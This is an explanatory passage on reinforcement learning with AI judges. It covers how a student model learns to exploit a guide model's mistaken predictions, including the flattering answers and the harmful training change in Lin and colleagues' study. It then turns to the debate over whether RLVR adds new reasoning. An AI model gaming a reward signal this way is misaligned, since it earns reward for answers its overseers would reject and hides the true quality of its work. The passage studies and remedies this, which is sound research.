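A guide may judge the student's early answers well and its later ones badly, because training changes what the student writes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked this decline by comparing the guide's judgments with real outcomes. The student, Qwen3.8-27B, proposed changes to how developers train small language models. The true reward for a proposal was the improvement it produced when tested, but a test could take dozens of hours on an expensive processor. For most proposals, the guide, GPT-6 Sol,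 therefore predicted the improvement, and that prediction was the reward. The guide's prompt contained the results of 100 real experiments.

To check the predictions, Lin and colleagues ran proposals that the student made on tasks outside its training. GPT-6 Sol ranked 72% of pairs correctly after 16 training steps but only 37% after 128 steps, which is worse than chance, even though GPT-6 Sol itself had not changed. Over the same period, the share of rewarded proposals that were in fact below average for their group rose from 18% to 55%.

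One proposal closely resembled the flattering answer in the example above. It changed how much text one of the small models processed between updates. GPT-6 Sol had no record of such a change and predicted a reward between 0.7 and 1.25, but the actual reward was about −1.46. The change rose from about 30% of the student's proposals for that model at first to 79% by step 64.

In a parallel run, Lin and colleagues paused at intervals, carried out some of the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest, and added the results to its prompt. The first batch included seven proposals with the harmful change, and five of them made the small model worse. GPT-6 Sol then predicted −1.66 for that change, and the share of proposals that included it fell to 8%. With these updates, GPT-6 Sol ranked between 61% and 69% of pairs correctly throughout the run, and it was still at 61% after 128 steps.

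The two runs produced different proposals, so the updated judge might have had easier proposals to rank. Lin and colleagues ruled this out by having GPT-6 Sol judge the same late proposals with both sets of records. At step 96 it ranked 46% of pairs correctly with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls. Developers often do this already by making only a few passes through the prompts. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the reward keeps rising after quality peaks. In the three-answer example, training should stop when the average score reaches 1, the score of a right answer. With a reward model for essays, no known score marks the peak, so a developer has to measure true quality or extrapolate from earlier runs.

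A KL penalty limits how far the student moves, and in theory a suitable $\beta$ would hold it near the peak. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have. The true score depended only on how far the student had moved. At a given distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

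Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests letting the limit grow with $\log(pM)$. Nobody knows $p$ for a real collection of prompts, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a limit when the amount of data changes than for setting one from scratch. It also assumes that the judge behind the labels is correct, so it doesn't protect against the guide's errors.

### Asking several judges

Another remedy is to combine several judges, in the hope that the others will correctly score an answer that one overrates. Suppose three judges score the answers in the example, and one of them gives the flattering answers 0. The average score for a flattering answer is then 1, the same as for a right answer, and at $\beta=0.1$ the student is right 97% of the time instead of 17%. Using the lowest of the three scores instead of the average raises this above 99.9%. Neither method changes the result if the flattery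 works on all three judges.

Judges with similar training are likely to miss the same errors, and the evidence is consistent with this. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, who wrote one of these studies in 2023, report in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles also help in another way, because several reward models are less likely than one to give all of a student's answers nearly the same score.

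### Refreshing the judge and checking against outcomes

If a reward model fails because the student has moved away from the answers it learned from, a developer can train a new one on the student's current answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula to project the effect. Splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, gives

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k),$$

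a gain of $b\,d\log k$ over a single stage. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, four stages would more than double the gain at the old peak. That is probably too good to be true. The projection assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every stage and that distances simply add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expect the formula to break down when the stages are very short.

Refreshing also fixes only one of the two kinds of error. If the new labels come from the same guide, the new reward model will predict the guide's preferences better, including the mistaken ones. In the three-answer example, it would again learn to give flattering answers 1.5. Lin and colleagues' updates worked because they added results from real experiments, which did not depend on GPT-6 Sol's judgments.

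They also compared ways of using a fixed number of experiments. The table shows the average measured improvement from proposals on new tasks, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. It covers the small models that, like most language models, write one token after another.

| Who wrote the proposals | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 real results in its prompt | 6.15 |
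| Student before training | −7.94 |
| Student, judge with 200 real results from the start | 14.76 |
| Student, judge with 100 results, then 100 random checks | 10.84 |
| Student, judge with 100 results, then 100 checks of top-rated proposals | 17.06 |

The student started well below its guide and finished well above it on a measure the guide did not control. The fourth row counts against the objection, because the judge's records never changed there and the student still overtook GPT-6 Sol within 96 steps. But the reward in every row drew on real experiments as well as the guide's predictions. The lead also came largely from one family of small models. Without that family, the student with top-rated checks averaged 4.42, and the best competing method averaged 3.09.

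Checking the top-rated proposals did better than checking random ones because it finds the mistakes that training is about to reinforce. In the three-answer example, ten random checks at the start have about a 10% chance of finding a flattering answer. If a developer samples 100 answers and checks only the one the judge rates highest, the chance is 63%. This approach can also work with few checks. Between steps 40 and 96, 69 new experiments kept GPT-6 Sol's feedback usable for more than 14,000 proposals.

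An outside check can also mislead. One of the random checks tested an unusual design change that happened to help in that experiment. GPT-6 Sol began to reward the change, and by step 96 it made up 53% of the student's proposals on new tasks for that family of models, even though it did harm there on average. Outside checks are also harder to get for most writing tasks. An experiment can show whether a proposed training method lowers a small model's error, but checking a summary or an essay usually means asking people.

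## The objection that reinforcement learning only brings out what the student could already do

A perfect reward would stop a student from learning its guide's errors, but another objection would remain. A student that trains on its own text can learn only from answers it already writes occasionally. On this view, training makes those answers more common but adds few new ones, so the starting model, not the guide, limits the student.

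Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the student writes all the text and an answer key or program tests supply the reward. These experiments have no guide, so they test the student's limit directly.

### Pass@k before and after training

A problem that a model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to its single-attempt score, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore compared trained students with their starting models using pass@k at large values of $k$. Pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts. Other groups had trained and released most of the students.

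| Task | Starting models | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B to 32B, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Answer key |
| Programming | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Program tests |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Answer key |

On all three tasks, the trained student led on a single attempt, but the starting model caught up and passed it as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained student at $k=128$. On the 2024 AIME contest, two students began nearly 30% ahead but still lost their lead. The starting models also solved almost every AIME problem that their trained students solved.

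In Yue and colleagues' own training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried performed similarly. Each left the student's single-attempt accuracy more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256, so none came close to making full use of what the student could already do.

Distillation gave a different result. Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored well above its starting model at every $k$ after it learned to reproduce worked solutions by its guide, DeepSeek-R1. Those solutions contained text that the student would not have written itself.

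In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more evenly, using the same starting model and dataset for both. With 256 attempts per problem, fine-tuning matched or raised the starting model's score on all six sets of mathematics problems, while reinforcement learning raised it on two and lowered it on four. On Minerva, the student trained by reinforcement learning led with one attempt, at 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 attempts, it scored 55.2%, below both the fine-tuned student (66.9%) and the starting model (63.2%).

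### Why training adds little and can lose something

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the student samples. Suppose training visits each problem ten times and samples eight answers on each visit. A right answer with a 1% chance per sample would then appear at least once 55% of the time, but one with a 1 in 10,000 chance would appear less than 1% of the time. In a test that allows 8,192 attempts, the rarer answer would appear 56% of the time. The starting model can therefore have a good chance of solving a problem in a large test but almost no chance of solving it during training.

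This explains why training adds few solutions, but not why it loses any. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the formula for the best student multiplies the probability of every right answer to a problem by the same factor, which is never below 1. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k then cannot fall at any $k$, so the losses must come from something the formula leaves out.

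One possible explanation is that the student uses the same strategies on many problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a shift between solution strategies that all problems share. Suppose strategy A solves eight problems out of ten, strategy B solves only the other two, and the student picks A 90% of the time. It scores 74% on one attempt and almost 100% within 64 attempts. Because A earns more reward overall, training makes the student pick it more often. Once the student picks A 99.9% of the time, it scores 80% on one attempt but only 81% within 64.

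In this example, the two problems with worse results after training are ones the starting model rarely solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also attributes the loss to problems like these, which a model usually fails on a single attempt but would solve given many.

Sharing can also help the student. Suppose a problem needs five skills and the student applies each one correctly 20% of the time. It solves the problem about three times in 10,000 attempts, too rarely for training to reinforce the correct answers. If easier problems teach it to apply each skill correctly 90% of the time, it will solve the hard problem 59% of the time, even though no answer to that problem earned a reward. Wu and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the new successes they found.

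### Longer training, and problems gained and lost

Liu, Diao and colleagues disputed this objection in *ProRL* (2025). According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they presented evidence that prolonged training can uncover behaviour that the starting model does not show even when sampled extensively. Their method keeps a KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference model with a newer version of the student.

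The formula for the best student shows why such resets could matter. Each stage multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 when $\beta=0.5$. Four stages then multiply the odds by about 3,000, which is enough to raise a success rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 23%. The student still has to find the right answer at least once during training.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *ProRL*, retested two versions of its 1.5-billion-parameter student along with several other models. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained student solved it and as lost if only the starting model did. Most models got 1,024 to 8,192 attempts, depending on the test, and OLMo 2 got 256.

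| Student | Gained | Lost | Solved by both | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 36 | 163 | 2,400 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 | 2,388 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 2,685 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | 2,418 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 2,474 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 83 | 104 | 761 | 599 |

Every student lost more problems than it gained. Testing the same model twice would also show some gains and losses, because rare successes come and go by chance, but there would be about as many of each. Chance could easily explain the small difference in the Phi-4 row, but not the differences in the ProRL rows.

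The raw counts also make the losses look worse than they are. ProRL's starting model had solved about three times as many problems as it had failed, so there were far more problems to lose than to gain. Version 2 lost 6.8% of the problems the starting model had solved and gained 5.7% of those the starting model had failed.

Results on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles, show how much the answer depends on the task. The percentages compare the starting model with version 1 of the ProRL student.

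| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts allowed | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

In graph colouring with 20 points, the starting model had solved only 41% of the puzzles after 1,024 attempts. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that training had greatly expanded what the model could solve, but most of the gap between the starting and trained models had disappeared by 4,096 attempts. Boxnet is better evidence for *ProRL*, because the gap there had not begun to close even after 16,384 attempts.

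However, ProRL had trained on puzzles from this collection and had learned the answer format that the scoring program required, which the starting model often did not follow. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted answers in other formats, so their comparison should be less sensitive to format than one that used the original scoring rules.

### What one success in thousands proves

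A model that fails all 8,192 attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it. The failures show only that its success rate is below about 1 in 2,700, with 95% confidence.

A success can also mislead, because most mathematics tests check only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would include the right answer to almost every problem. With that many attempts, the starting model scored 93.3% on the 2024 AIME and ProRL scored 83.3%. This lead is therefore weak evidence that the starting model could solve more problems by reasoning.

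Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes to see how many were lucky. On the hardest school mathematics problems each model solved, the starting model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25, and the trained student to 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems, the starting model had one for five of six and the student for four of six. So luck explains some successes but not most, at least with the smaller numbers of attempts Yue and colleagues used. The programming results are more convincing, because a program that passes every test is rarely a lucky guess, and the starting models caught up with the trained ones there too.

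The length limit on answers can also distort the comparison. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that a tight limit cuts off more of the starting model's answers, which tend to be longer, and can create a crossing of the two curves or hide one. ProRL's training, for example, shortened the average mathematics answer from about 10,400 tokens to 6,500. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* counts a crossing as real only if, on the same problems, the trained student is significantly ahead at a small $k$ and significantly behind at a larger one.

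Lucky guesses can make a trained student look better too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports three problems from the 2025 AIME that only a student trained with its new method solved. The starting model and a student trained with GRPO failed in all 4,096 attempts at each problem. But the successful student was right only 15 times in 12,288 attempts, and random guessing would be right about 12 times. The paper shows that the other two models gave these 15 solutions a low probability. That is consistent with new reasoning, but also with a student whose wrong answers have become more varied.

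### Recent results on both sides

*AuXSpec* (2026) has some of the strongest evidence for expansion. Its 27-billion-parameter student learned to write formal specifications of what a program should do. Within 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the student trained with reinforcement learning solved 33 that its starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The trained student solved 88.2% of the problems within eight attempts, more than the starting model solved within 256 (85.7%). But the gap between the two models narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained student had almost no problems left to solve.

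In *KARL* (2026), agents that search for information also began to solve training prompts they had previously failed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but only sharpened what the model already did when applied after supervised fine-tuning. However, a test with 32 attempts cannot distinguish a new ability from one the model already had but rarely showed.

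*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) deliberately changed the starting model's probabilities. Initially improbable responses were harder to learn, but students learned even behaviours that had almost no probability at first when a correct reward gave enough credit for partial progress. An all-or-nothing reward gives no such credit, so some of the limit comes from the reward and not from reinforcement learning in general.

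On the other side, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems. The trained models improved mostly by finishing their answers within the length limit and being right more reliably. They rarely solved a problem that the starting model had failed eight times. Eight attempts are few, but more could only have added to the problems the starting models solved. Yang also checked whether reasoning steps that seemed new in the trained models' physics solutions appeared in the starting models' answers. In a random sample of ten that a person confirmed, nine did.

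*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on four years of AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Letting the base model write the answers, but substituting the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed, recovered 90.5% of that gain. They differed at about 4% of positions, so the base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once the trained model supplied a few tokens. Making the base model favour its own most probable answers did not reliably produce the same gain, so this kind of sharpening does not fully explain what training adds.

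Reinforcement learning seems most likely to add new abilities when the starting model is weak at the task and the reward can guide it through intermediate steps. In contest mathematics, where developers have already trained their models heavily, the evidence favours the view that it only brings out what the model could already do.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, a student may improve even when its reward is nearly worthless. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math 7B only on text it wrote itself, and replaced the answer key with progressively worse rewards.

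| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from the uninformative rewards and sometimes got worse. The difference probably comes from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math 7B often reasons by writing code that it cannot run. Before reinforcement learning, it did so in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share with code above 90%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 8 points, only part of the 21-point gain from random rewards.

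In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, the rule that limits each update. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 1% gets no further push once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%, though clipping still limits how far it can fall. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so on balance this asymmetry strengthens the student's existing habits, which helps if those habits are good.

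Contaminated tests may also explain some of the gain. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than the answer key changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The older problems may have been in the Qwen models' pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates shortcuts to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) counters that the problems in its training set do not appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and finds that random rewards with clipping mainly make the student's choices less varied.

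*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* adds that random rewards can help when the training prompts are narrow and the model already favours the right answers, but do harm when the prompts are broad. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the simpler concern that some gains may vanish if researchers give the starting model a better prompt.

It is easy to credit a guide's judgements for gains of this kind. For instance, a small Qwen student gained 13 points on school mathematics when DeepSeek V4 Flash supplied the reward. That guide tended to favour correct answers, but the gain alone does not show how much its judgements contributed. A second run with random rewards, and a student from another model family, would help separate the guide's contribution from the student's.

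### Why the student can still surpass its guide

Suppose a student solves 20% of a set of problems on one attempt and 80% within 64 attempts, while its guide solves 60% on one attempt. If training makes the student's rare correct solutions common, its single-attempt score rises towards 80% and passes the guide's, even if the student learns no solutions that it could not already write.

Training will not always get the student that far. If it left a gap of 40 points, as it did in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the student would stop at 40%, well below its guide. On hard graph colouring, by contrast, ProRL closed nearly the whole gap. The reward, whether from an answer key or the guide, also has to pick out the rare successes.

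The objection therefore applies only to problems that the student cannot solve even occasionally. A student may sometimes solve a problem that its guide never does. Training that made this success reliable would take the student past its guide in the most demanding sense, even if it added nothing new. This cannot happen when the guide is the student's own starting model, because both can solve the same problems. For problems it cannot solve at all, the student needs more than a judge, such as openings from a guide that take it to points it would not find alone.

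How much a student gains from a guide also seems to depend more on the student than on the guide. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) paired 13 open models in every combination of student and guide. The student had up to ten attempts at a problem, and after each failure the guide explained what was wrong. A program or an answer key checked each attempt. The student's identity accounted for 77.1% to 96.5% of the variation in gains, depending on the task, and the guide's identity accounted for 1.3% to 12.4%.

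This study put the feedback in the student's prompt and never updated its parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to reinforcement learning. They also include improvement unrelated to the feedback, because some students solve more problems just by trying again. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved within ten attempts.

| Task | Student retries without feedback | Student gives itself feedback | Best guide for each student |
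|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Contest programming | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Language puzzles | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

A well-chosen guide added 9 to 17 points over retrying, so the guide still mattered for any given student. But the best guide was not always the best problem solver. When Cupiał and colleagues compared two guides for the same student, the guide that solved fewer problems on its own produced the better results in 29% to 41% of cases.
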